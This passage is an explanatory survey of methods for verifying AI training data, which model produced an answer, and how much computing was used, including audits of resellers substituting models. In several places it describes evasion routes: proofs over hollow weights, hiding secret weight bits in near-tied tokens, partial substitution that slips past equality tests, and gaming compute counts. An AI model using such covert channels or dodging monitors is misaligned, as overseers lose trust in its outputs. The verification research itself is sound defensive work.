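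A signature would not make the claims true, and Tan and colleagues accept that the gate could miss a subtle backdoor. They have proposed the gate but have not yet measured how well it works or how much it slows people down.

A developer that cannot publish its data can let outsiders search it without seeing it. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, tried this with OpenMined, which makes software for working with private data. An outside evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on mock data with the same structure as the real dataset. EleutherAI reviewed the program, ran it on more than 200,000 private documents and checked the results before releasing a summary.

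The evaluator searched for three fairly harmless biological agents, as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The search for the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* found 79 per cent of the relevant documents, and 79 per cent of the documents it returned were relevant. The search for influenza found 57 per cent of the relevant documents, and only 21 per cent of those it returned were relevant. The aim was only to learn whether the dataset contained any such material, so a search could miss many documents and still give the right answer. If a dataset had five relevant documents and the search had an independent 57 per cent chance of finding each, it would miss all five only about 1.5 per cent of the time. The real misses were not independent, however, since many of the missed documents were about commercial products and laboratory reagents. If a dataset's only relevant documents were of that kind, the search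 could wrongly indicate that it had none.

The evaluator also had to trust that EleutherAI had run the search on the promised dataset. EleutherAI and OpenMined leave confirming this to future work. A developer could commit to its dataset before training and prove that the search used the same files, but the evaluator would still need a reliable training record to know that the model was trained on those files and no others.

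## Tests of methods that show which model answered

Even with a complete training record, a customer could not tell whether the recorded model had answered a particular question. The provider has to support the claim that the weights it committed to earlier produced this answer from this prompt with these settings. Grace Kind divides the claim into four parts: the prompt reaches the model unchanged, the provider applies the requested settings, the requested model runs, and its output reaches the customer unchanged.

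Each part of the claim can be false separately. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) mentions providers that store the weights with fewer digits to save money, remove some weights, or alter the customer's prompt for commercial reasons. The settings matter because a model usually draws each token at random from its probabilities. If the provider also picks the random numbers, it can generate ten answers and send the one it likes best, and the claim would be true of all ten. A strict version of the claim therefore fixes the random numbers in advance or specifies greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token.

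Publishing a hash of the large model's weights file does not prove that the large model answered. The provider can keep that file on a disk, send the question to a smaller model, and sign the hash and the smaller model's reply together. Proof also requires evidence that the reply was calculated using the weights in the file.

A claim about which model answered is easier to check than a claim about training. Many training histories can lead to the same weights, but the weights, prompt, settings and random numbers together determine the answer, apart from rounding differences. Anyone who has all four can recalculate the answer later. Statistical tests based only on sending questions can reveal a substituted model over many replies, whereas most of the methods below are meant to verify which model produced a single reply.

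### Hardware attestation

With attestation, a chip's signature links an answer to the model that produced it. The provider runs the model in a protected part of the machine, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change what happens there. The start-up measurements cover the processor's software and the graphics chips' firmware, but the weights usually arrive later, as data, so the program hashes them as it loads them and adds the hash to the signed statement. It also creates a key pair and includes the public key in the statement.

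If the hashes in the statement match the published ones, the customer encrypts the question with the program's public key, so only the program can decrypt it. The program then generates a reply and signs it together with hashes of the question, the settings and the weights.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a similar arrangement, developed with Pattern Labs, in which only servers proven trustworthy can decrypt the data. The arrangement is meant to keep users' data and Anthropic's weights secret. To show customers which model had answered, a provider would also have to let them check the measurements.

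Attestation requires little extra computing from a provider that has suitable hardware, mostly to encrypt data as it moves between chips. But somebody still has to inspect the program, which could contain a rule that forwards easy questions to a cheaper model. For this reason, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* distinguishes attesting to a measured environment from proving the computation inside it.

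Wang and colleagues also point to side-channel attacks on such hardware, which extract secrets from clues such as how long an operation takes. An attacker who obtained a signing key this way could sign statements about programs that never ran. Physical attacks reported in 2025 weakened the guarantee further.

### Why a finished answer is cheaper to check

Checking a model's answer takes much less time than writing it. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a model that writes 500 tokens has to run 500 times in a row. Each time, the chips fetch the weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A checker already has all 500 tokens, so it can process the question and answer together in a single pass, fetching the weights once. Providers use the same kind of pass, called prefill, to read a customer's prompt.

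According to Wang and colleagues, this check takes about 1 per cent of the time it took to generate the answer. It uses about as many arithmetic operations as generation but saves time by doing them together. A busy provider that generates answers for many customers at once already shares some of the work of fetching data from memory, so the check would save less time there.

The pass over the finished text gives the model's probabilities for the next token at every position, and the checker compares them with the token that actually follows. Working from the finished text also keeps small errors from spreading, because one disagreement affects only one comparison. If the checker generated the answer again instead, one different token early on could change everything after it.

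### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

Recomputation requires the weights, which many companies keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer check the calculation without them, but such proofs used to take far too long. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Another system, zkLLM, took 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion weights and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. Based on those zkLLM times, *DiFR* repeats an estimate of about 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proving a 2,000-token answer, which is probably much too high because a provider commits to its weights only once and a single pass can cover many tokens.

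*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the finished output sequence is correct as a whole, so the proof doesn't have to encode the compute-intensive generation process. A neural network consists largely of long sums, which DeepProve handles with the sum-check protocol. This protocol uses a series of random questions to reduce a claim about a long sum to a claim about one random point, which is much quicker to check. For other operations, such as exponentials, a prover can use a lookup argument to show that each input and its output appear as a pair in an agreed table.

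DeepProve can prove about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 a minute for the newer Gemma 3. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. At 86 tokens a minute, proving a 500-token answer would take nearly six minutes. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which works on a much larger model. Anthropic built it with collaborators at several institutions, including EPFL and MIT, and the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights.

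The provider first encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that this step takes about 39 minutes and that its result can be used for about 16 million requests. For each request, the provider records the multiplications, rounding and other operations that produced the reply, and generates a proof that they used the committed weights and followed the model's rules. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

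Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for any one token. Many of its layers contain 128 blocks of weights, called experts, and a component called the router picks one for each token. FlashProve saves work by proving the calculations of only the chosen expert. It also proves that the router chose correctly, since a provider could otherwise substitute a more convenient expert. The proof hides which expert ran.

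One H100, a high-end graphics chip, takes about 58 seconds to prove a single request of 1,024 tokens. It can prove 24 requests together in about 223 seconds, or just over 9 seconds each. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that each proof is 18.78 MB, several thousand times the size of the text it covers, and that checking it takes about 17 seconds on ordinary processor cores.

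An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. Its proof filled 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a much smaller machine and proved a somewhat different task, so the difference in proving times is not a fair measure of the improvement.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese-language account of the technical report, describes how the normal run was measured. The researchers ran an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a program for serving models, and measured only the prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt. Proving 24 requests took about 72 times as much GPU time, and the ratio reached about 94 at the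 heaviest load tested. Writing a reply usually takes longer than reading text of the same length, so the ratio would probably be lower if the normal run included writing the reply.

The headline speed of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the request, including the customer's prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only the first token of the reply, confirming that it was the model's top choice. A separate test checked every token of the reply and took no measurably longer, but the researchers put its speed at about 39 tokens a second when they counted only the reply tokens.

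The provider sends the reply first and produces the proof afterwards so that customers don't have to wait. A customer could therefore act on a tampered answer before discovering that it had no valid proof. But the customer can also wait until the replies have arrived before choosing which ones the provider must prove. If the provider had used another model for a tenth of its replies, demanding proofs of 30 chosen at random would expose it about 96 per cent of the time. At the speed for 24 requests, one H100 would produce those proofs in about five minutes.

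A provider could still draft a reply with a cheaper model. But a proof that covers every token can exist only if the committed model would have chosen the same tokens, so the customer has received the right text.

### Limits of the proofs

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. A model that wrote several thousand tokens of working before answering 29 would exceed this limit. noze reports a 16,000-token limit for a proof system that the start-up Attestable announced in August 2026, with early benchmarks on a single H100.

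The proof also applies to a version of Maverick that the researchers converted to whole numbers. A provider that answers customers with the usual decimal version may sometimes get a different token because of rounding, and its honest reply would then fail the check. To avoid this, the provider would have to serve the whole-number version, whose answers may differ slightly in quality.

Anyone can download Maverick's weights and calculate the commitment, but if a company keeps its weights secret, its customers see only a short value that they cannot check against the weights. The company could give a worse model a famous model's name and still produce valid proofs for every reply. FlashProve does not hide the model's architecture, so customers could detect a small model, but the provider could fill a large architecture with weights that do almost nothing. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on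 proofs for commercial APIs, cites work on a "Hollow-LLM attack" that uses computationally trivial weights.

An outside evaluator could reduce this problem by testing the model and requiring proofs against the same commitment. Customers who received proofs against it would know that their replies came from the weights the evaluator had tested, whatever name the company used.

The software could also contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that their protocol is sound, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean that agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so people have to compare them by hand. The program that generates proofs has not been formally verified. A mistake in it should not let a false claim pass a correct verifier, but it could leak information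 about the weights.

孙 describes a further use that Anthropic has suggested. Before releasing a software update, a developer could prove that a particular model had used at least a million tokens looking for security flaws in it and found none. This would show that the search took place, but the developer could have left out another search that did find a flaw.

### Recomputing an answer despite rounding

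A checker who has the weights can skip the proof and recompute the answer. The recomputed numbers rarely match the originals exactly, because chips keep a limited number of digits and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which the chip rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010.

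Each activation depends on thousands of such additions, and a chip groups them differently depending on its type and how many requests it is handling, which can change the result slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks. This can happen even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From* (Ronan, 2026) traced this variation in Qwen3 models running on vLLM to the order of requests, stored compiled code, the device and the state of the server.

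*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares such results using a locality-sensitive hash, which preserves enough information to show whether two sets of numbers are close. An ordinary hash would not work, because the smallest difference changes it completely. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer after every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes, or about 4 kilobytes for a 500-token answer. The checker runs the model over the finished text and tests whether the resulting activations are close enough to the recorded ones.

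*TOPLOC* detected every change its developers made to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision in their tests, and raised no false alarms, even across different types of chip. The tests don't show whether it would detect other kinds of change. Customers who can't rerun the model themselves also have to trust whoever does.

If the checker only matched activations, a provider could write the answer with a cheap model, then run the advertised model once over the finished text and record its activations. The record would be genuine, but the advertised model would not have chosen the words. To detect this, the checker can also test whether the advertised model would have picked each token. This test works best if both sides use the same random numbers, since many different tokens are plausible under random sampling.

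The checker must accept either token when two are nearly tied. An attacker who controlled the server could use the choice between them to send hidden information, such as pieces of the model's secret weights. If one token in 20 were a near-tie between two options, a 500-token reply could carry 25 bits. Statistical checks can limit how much information is hidden this way but cannot eliminate it.

Providers could remove the slack by making their chips produce identical results every time, which would let a checker demand an exact match. In 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab made a model's outputs independent of how many requests the chips handled together, but its software processed about 20 per cent fewer tokens in the same time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has since reported a much smaller slowdown for its V4 model.

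### Committees and partial checks

VeriLLM is designed for networks where strangers rent out their chips, so no single party can be trusted to rerun the model. One worker answers the question and commits to its intermediate activations with a Merkle tree. A small, randomly chosen committee then recomputes the activations in a single pass and compares the results, allowing for rounding differences.

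Committee members have an incentive to approve answers without checking them, because most answers are honest and the approval will usually be right. VeriLLM therefore makes members commit to their own activations before it reveals which ones they must show. Members who cannot support their verdict lose a deposit. The network also uses the same workers to answer and to check, and at the start of a job a worker usually cannot tell which task it is doing.

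The protocol needs only one honest member on the committee, because that member can publish evidence of a mismatch, and a zero-knowledge proof can settle the dispute if necessary. This requirement is much easier to meet than an honest majority. If a fifth of a large network is dishonest and each committee has three members, about 0.8 per cent of committees would have no honest member, while about 10.4 per cent would have a dishonest majority.

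A checker can save more work by examining only part of the calculation. In one design from 2026, the provider commits to every intermediate value, the checker picks random paths from the output back to the input, and the provider reveals only the values along those paths. The design assumes that models that behave differently also have different values throughout the calculation, so a small sample is likely to expose a substitute. Researchers found this pattern in Llama-2-7B and in small image classifiers, and their attempts to fake a convincing set of values failed. The proving time fell from minutes to milliseconds.

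The saving weakens soundness, and a determined provider may find a better way to fake the values. Repeated checks can reasonably protect against a provider trying to save money over thousands of replies, but a single check gives much less assurance about one important answer.

The same researchers describe a version with two competing servers. If the servers disagree, a referee compares their values halfway through the calculation, then repeats the comparison within the half that contains the first disagreement. In a calculation with a million steps, about 20 rounds narrow the dispute to one step, which the referee can calculate. The method requires at least one honest server, and both must round numbers in the same way.

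None of these methods shows how the developer trained the model or whether it is safe. A model with a hidden backdoor can run on attested hardware, produce valid proofs and pass every recomputation.

| Method | Whom or what the checker trusts | Cost | Largest model tested, or limit on size | What stays unproved about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to tampering | Close to an ordinary run | Any model that fits on the protected chips | Whether the measured program sends some questions elsewhere |
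| DeepProve | The cryptography and the verifying program | About 0.7 seconds of proving per token for Gemma 3 | Gemma 3 | Whether secret weights deserve the name on the bill |
| FlashProve | The cryptography and the verifying program | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of prefill | 400 billion weights, with at most 1,024 tokens per request | Whether secret weights deserve the name on the bill |
| Opening part of the trace | An observed difference between models' intermediate values | Milliseconds of proving | 7 billion weights | Whether any single answer is genuine, beyond a modest probability |
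| *TOPLOC* | Whoever reruns the model | One pass over the finished text | Any model the checker can run | Which model chose the words, if the checker compares only activations |
| VeriLLM | At least one honest committee member | About 1% of generation time for each check | Any model the network can run | Whether the answer is genuine, if the whole committee colludes |

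## Measurements of how much computing was done

Proofs of an answer and replays of training steps check declared work. Enforcing a limit on computing also requires counting all the work behind a model and detecting undeclared work.

### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the computing in a pretraining run with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When a model processes a token, each weight (also called a parameter) takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Calculating the gradients takes about 4 more. Models such as Llama 4 Maverick use only some of their weights for each token, so only those weights are counted.

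Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The model in this example is 10 per cent below the threshold. If its developer later spends 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold even though the number of weights has not changed.

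Reinforcement learning needs a slightly different count, because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Writing takes about 2 operations per weight for each token, and learning takes 6. Writing therefore accounts for a quarter of the computing if the developer trains on every attempt, and about 77 per cent if the model writes ten attempts for each one it learns from.

A second method calculates the total from the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast they worked. If a chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and training achieves 40 per cent of that, the pretraining run above would occupy about 8,700 chips for 30 days. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes both methods and suggests comparing their results to check a declared total. The comparison depends on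 an accurate figure for how busy the chips were. Multiplying the same chip time by the peak speed, without adjusting for the 40 per cent, would give 2.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the threshold.

### What counts towards the total

Honest people can also disagree about which operations to count. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* counting every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. It excludes recomputation, in which a developer saves memory by discarding intermediate values and calculating them again when needed. Recomputing all of these values would raise the 6 in the formula to about 8, and the example run would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the chips do this extra work, a measurement of their activity would put the run over the threshold, while a correct declaration under the Forum's rules would put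 it under.

The Forum also leaves out versions of a model that the developer discards, and accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent. Models that work together but were never trained together count separately, so a product that combines two such models of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would stay below the threshold.

Erben and colleagues would by default count all computing that contributes directly to the weights of a deployed model, and allow exclusions only under stated criteria. They admit that what to count is not a purely scientific question, because the answer depends on the purpose of the rule. They recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, since the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) adds that a counting rule should be hard to game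 and should not discourage responsible risk management. If safety work counted toward a FLOP limit, for example, developers would have a reason to do less of it.

### What a finished model reveals

A verifier who has the weights can count them, but the formula also needs the number of training tokens, which the weights do not record. Outsiders with only an API usually have to guess both numbers from clues such as the price of the service.

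Public estimates of how much computing a model took can be quite inaccurate. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that such estimates had typically been too high for Claude models. Most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier.

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates, responded the next day in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models began with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, and now offered a different set of assumptions. The formula gives these totals:

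| | Weights used per token | Training tokens per weight | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guess | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Nesov also assumed that Anthropic uses its chips less efficiently, to keep the revised guess consistent with its prices. The public evidence fits both rows, although one total is four times the other. Even the revised guess may be wrong, because Anthropic did not say which models were below 10²⁶.

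An outsider cannot work out how much computing went into a model from its abilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a much lower score, 137 against 149. The companies measured loss on different data, so comparisons between companies are rough.

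Better training methods also make a fixed threshold less useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

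### Finding runs that nobody declared

Anthropic's figure is a declared total, which replays and proofs could test, but finding undeclared runs is a separate task. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why undeclared runs are hard to rule out. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, so a state that bans large training runs needs some way to check an owner's claim that it uses its chips only for inference (running finished models).

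Shavit proposed a framework for this in 2023. Each chip's firmware would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model held in the chip's memory. For every saved copy, the developer would have to produce a training record that leads to those weights. A copy without a valid record would point to an undeclared run. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could stockpile them without inspectors knowing.

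Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If an undeclared run used 5,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, inspecting 90 would find at least one of the 5,000 about 99 per cent of the time. Sampling works much better here than for a leaked answer key, because a large run leaves traces on thousands of chips.

Shavit accepted that the framework could not cover small training runs. By 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to find some of them. Those chips set a lower limit on the size of run that inspectors could reliably detect. The framework therefore works only while the most dangerous models need a great deal of computing.

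This is why Anthropic's disclosure worried some supporters of compute limits. On the assumptions used above, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 96,000 chips for 30 days, and 10²⁵ takes about 9,600. The forum user backslashN argued that unmonitored chips might soon be enough to train a dangerous model, or might already be enough. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require. If a model needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and better methods cut that by a factor of three, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP.

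### Network taps and sampled re-execution

Shavit's design relies on firmware inside the chips, which rival governments may not trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, puts the monitoring outside the chips. The main instrument is a network tap, a simple device that copies the traffic on a cable and would be added to existing data centres.

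The tap hashes the traffic and sends the verifier only the signed hashes, while the prover stores the traffic itself. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover must bring the matching data into a room with no connection to the outside. Computers there check the data against the hashes and run the declared work again. If the prover claimed that a permitted model was answering questions, that model should reproduce the recorded replies. Only a result in a format agreed by both sides, such as whether the work matched, leaves the room.

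Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The prover receives a copy of everything the tap sends out and can check it for secrets. The verifier relies on several separately built devices to compute the same hashes, and on guards and inspections to make sure nobody has rewired them.

Cankaya wants evidence about every piece of work because totals are enough to answer only a few questions. A developer's total FLOP, or the share used for training, would not show whether the developer deployed only approved models or kept their reasoning readable. The system should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

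The check doesn't have to catch every violation. A state that wants to appear compliant will be deterred if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss it would then suffer, exceeds what it expects to gain. If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, any chance above 0.1 per cent is enough. But a mismatch may also come from a faulty chip or a software error. A cheating state could blame every alarm on such faults, and a verifier that treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya leaves the procedure for distinguishing faults from cheating to be worked out, and describes the analysis of possible attacks as under-developed.

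### Measuring the current

Electrical measurements provide much less information about the work, but a verifier can take them without seeing any data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU (a graphics chip, the usual kind for AI) while it was idle, training a model or running one. Kimpson used a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire placed around a cable to sense its current.

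A detection program learned only what the permitted work, idling and inference, looked like and flagged anything that did not fit, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

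At a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although a single alarm is too little data to estimate the rate well. A verifier looking for large training runs could ignore brief alarms and respond only when many chips raised them for hours, provided that ordinary changes in the declared work did not trigger alarms on many chips at once.

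The method depends heavily on what is in the recording of permitted work. If some of that work is missing, the monitor raises obvious false alarms. When the recording contained no idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of declared idling. But if the recording includes training, the monitor can later miss hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work. A verifier would have to check independently what the chip was doing during the recording, perhaps by re-executing the work. The coil also cannot identify which model is running, so it could support a ban on training but not a list of approved models.

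### Audited disclosure

Companies could start by keeping accounts of their computing and having an auditor check them. In November 2026, Lifland argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any restriction on AI development needs such accounts, because a company could otherwise do the restricted work on unmonitored computers.

Lifland also thinks that delaying training runs is not enough, because researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime and progress could jump when training resumed. Limiting the computing a company uses for research would slow that research too, but a verifier can enforce the limit only by knowing what all the company's chips are used for.

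A week later, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) set out how the accounts would work. The company would log every job with its GPU-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. It would convert the hours to a common unit, because chips differ in speed, and sort the jobs by purpose. In one invented disclosure, 64 per cent of computing capacity goes to research that makes models more capable, 19 per cent goes to serving customers and 7 per cent sits idle, with the rest divided among smaller uses. The company might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would then verify the disclosure.

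The sorting takes judgement. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and concede that a precise definition is hard to give. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to misreport. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then. This estimate rests on argument, as nobody has yet measured the error in a real audit.

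An error of that size matters more for some rules than for others. If it means 6 per cent of all the company's computing, a company that reported spending 20 per cent on capabilities research might be spending 26 per cent, still far below the 64 per cent in the example. But for a company with 100,000 chips of the kind described above, 6 per cent over 90 days is about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the EU threshold, so an audit that could verify a large shift away from research could still miss an entire training run.

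Anthropic has already published a breakdown of its own in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also announces plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations access the company's internal systems and data to monitor such figures.

### Whether to verify inference first

Some researchers want to start with a simpler rule that monitored chips may only run approved models. Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that AI 2040, a published plan for managing advanced AI, recommends starting with this rule and adding verified training later. The technical argument is that a verifier can rerun an approved model and compare the replies, without having to judge whether a training run stayed within its limits. The rule would suit an agreed worldwide pause on training.

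*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that even partial controls might work. It proposes, for example, wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase a newly trained model before anyone could finish copying it elsewhere. The paper's guess is that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that would still work under these conditions, unless AI greatly sped up their research.

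Lui supports this work but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into it. Training verification is probably harder, but it would let some training continue under agreed limits. If governments have only inference checks when they negotiate, they can verify a pause but not a training limit such as 10²⁵ FLOP.

The boundary between training and inference has also become less clear. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning with ten attempts for each one used, more than three-quarters of the computing went to running the model. A monitor that detects only that a chip is doing inference cannot distinguish text meant for a customer from text meant for the next round of training. The verifier would have to trace where the text went or check that every model in use stayed the same.

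Neither kind of verification is ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

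## Tracing models, data and results from outside

Most ways of measuring computation require the owner of the chips to let in inspectors or instruments. Customers, rivals and authors rarely get that access, but they can study what a company releases, such as replies from its service, the weights of an open model or a published proof.

### Which model is answering

A customer who suspects a substitution can compare the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test of whether the two sets of answers come from one distribution. The auditor sends the same prompts to both many times. To score the similarity of two answers to a prompt, the auditor counts the positions where they have the same token or character. The distance between the sets is then:

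average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two trusted answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two of the service's answers match at 14, and a trusted answer and a service answer match at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If the same model with the same settings had written all the answers, the three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero. To learn how large a distance chance can produce, the auditor can combine the two sets, split the answers at random into two new sets, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the original one.

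With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77.4 per cent of the time (the median across types of alteration). It detected every swap between unrelated models, but detected some swaps within the Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one of four Llama models, against Meta's own weights, and 11 failed. They set the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent, so chance alone would be expected to produce less than one failure. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and the output of its Llama 3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

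A failure shows that the answers differ from those of Meta's weights, but the cause could be a hidden system prompt or a different temperature (the setting that controls how randomly words are chosen). In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts, temperature or supplied documents of honest services and ran the equality test on them. The test raised an alarm in 29 of 30 trials. The answers probably did differ in those trials, but nobody had substituted a model.

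Their own test uses obscure factual questions that a model answers the same way each time, even when it is wrong. Other models are less likely to give the same answer, and a new system prompt seldom changes it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with its own earlier answers on 1.3 per cent of 224 questions. Allowing for sampling error, its true rate could be about 4.5 per cent, or ten questions. One reseller's "Claude Sonnet 4.6" disagreed with those answers on 13.4 per cent, or about 30 questions. In the trials with varied settings, the test detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms.

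Newer tests are also cheap. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they favour. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five US cents. The claimed model can still fail if its settings have changed, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish a substitute from the claimed model running with hidden prompts or tools. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged 78 per cent of substitutions and only 8 per cent of small temperature changes, but also 61 per cent of changes in how much reasoning the same model did.

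A dishonest provider can make cheating harder to detect by substituting only some of the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed a large model's answers with answers from a version that stored its weights less precisely. When the less precise version supplied a fifth of the answers, the equality test raised an alarm about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model, so Fang and colleagues generate fresh questions. In their simulations, two rounds of questions detected mixing 95 per cent of the time once the substitute handled a large enough share of requests. That share ranged from 15 to 55 per cent, depending on the models.

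*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a different method for an auditor who has a local copy of the advertised model. The auditor ranks each answer from the service against about 100 from the local copy. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so too many ranks at one end reveal a difference.

Field audits since 2025 have found many discrepancies. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, and six of the flagged endpoints were for Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive version on one.

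In an audit of resellers by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 11 of 24 connections failed. The researchers also measured error rates on services they had set up themselves. Their fingerprinting method wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. The equality test wrongly flagged 4.7 per cent and missed 18.7 per cent. At a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, 24 honest connections would produce fewer than one failure on average.

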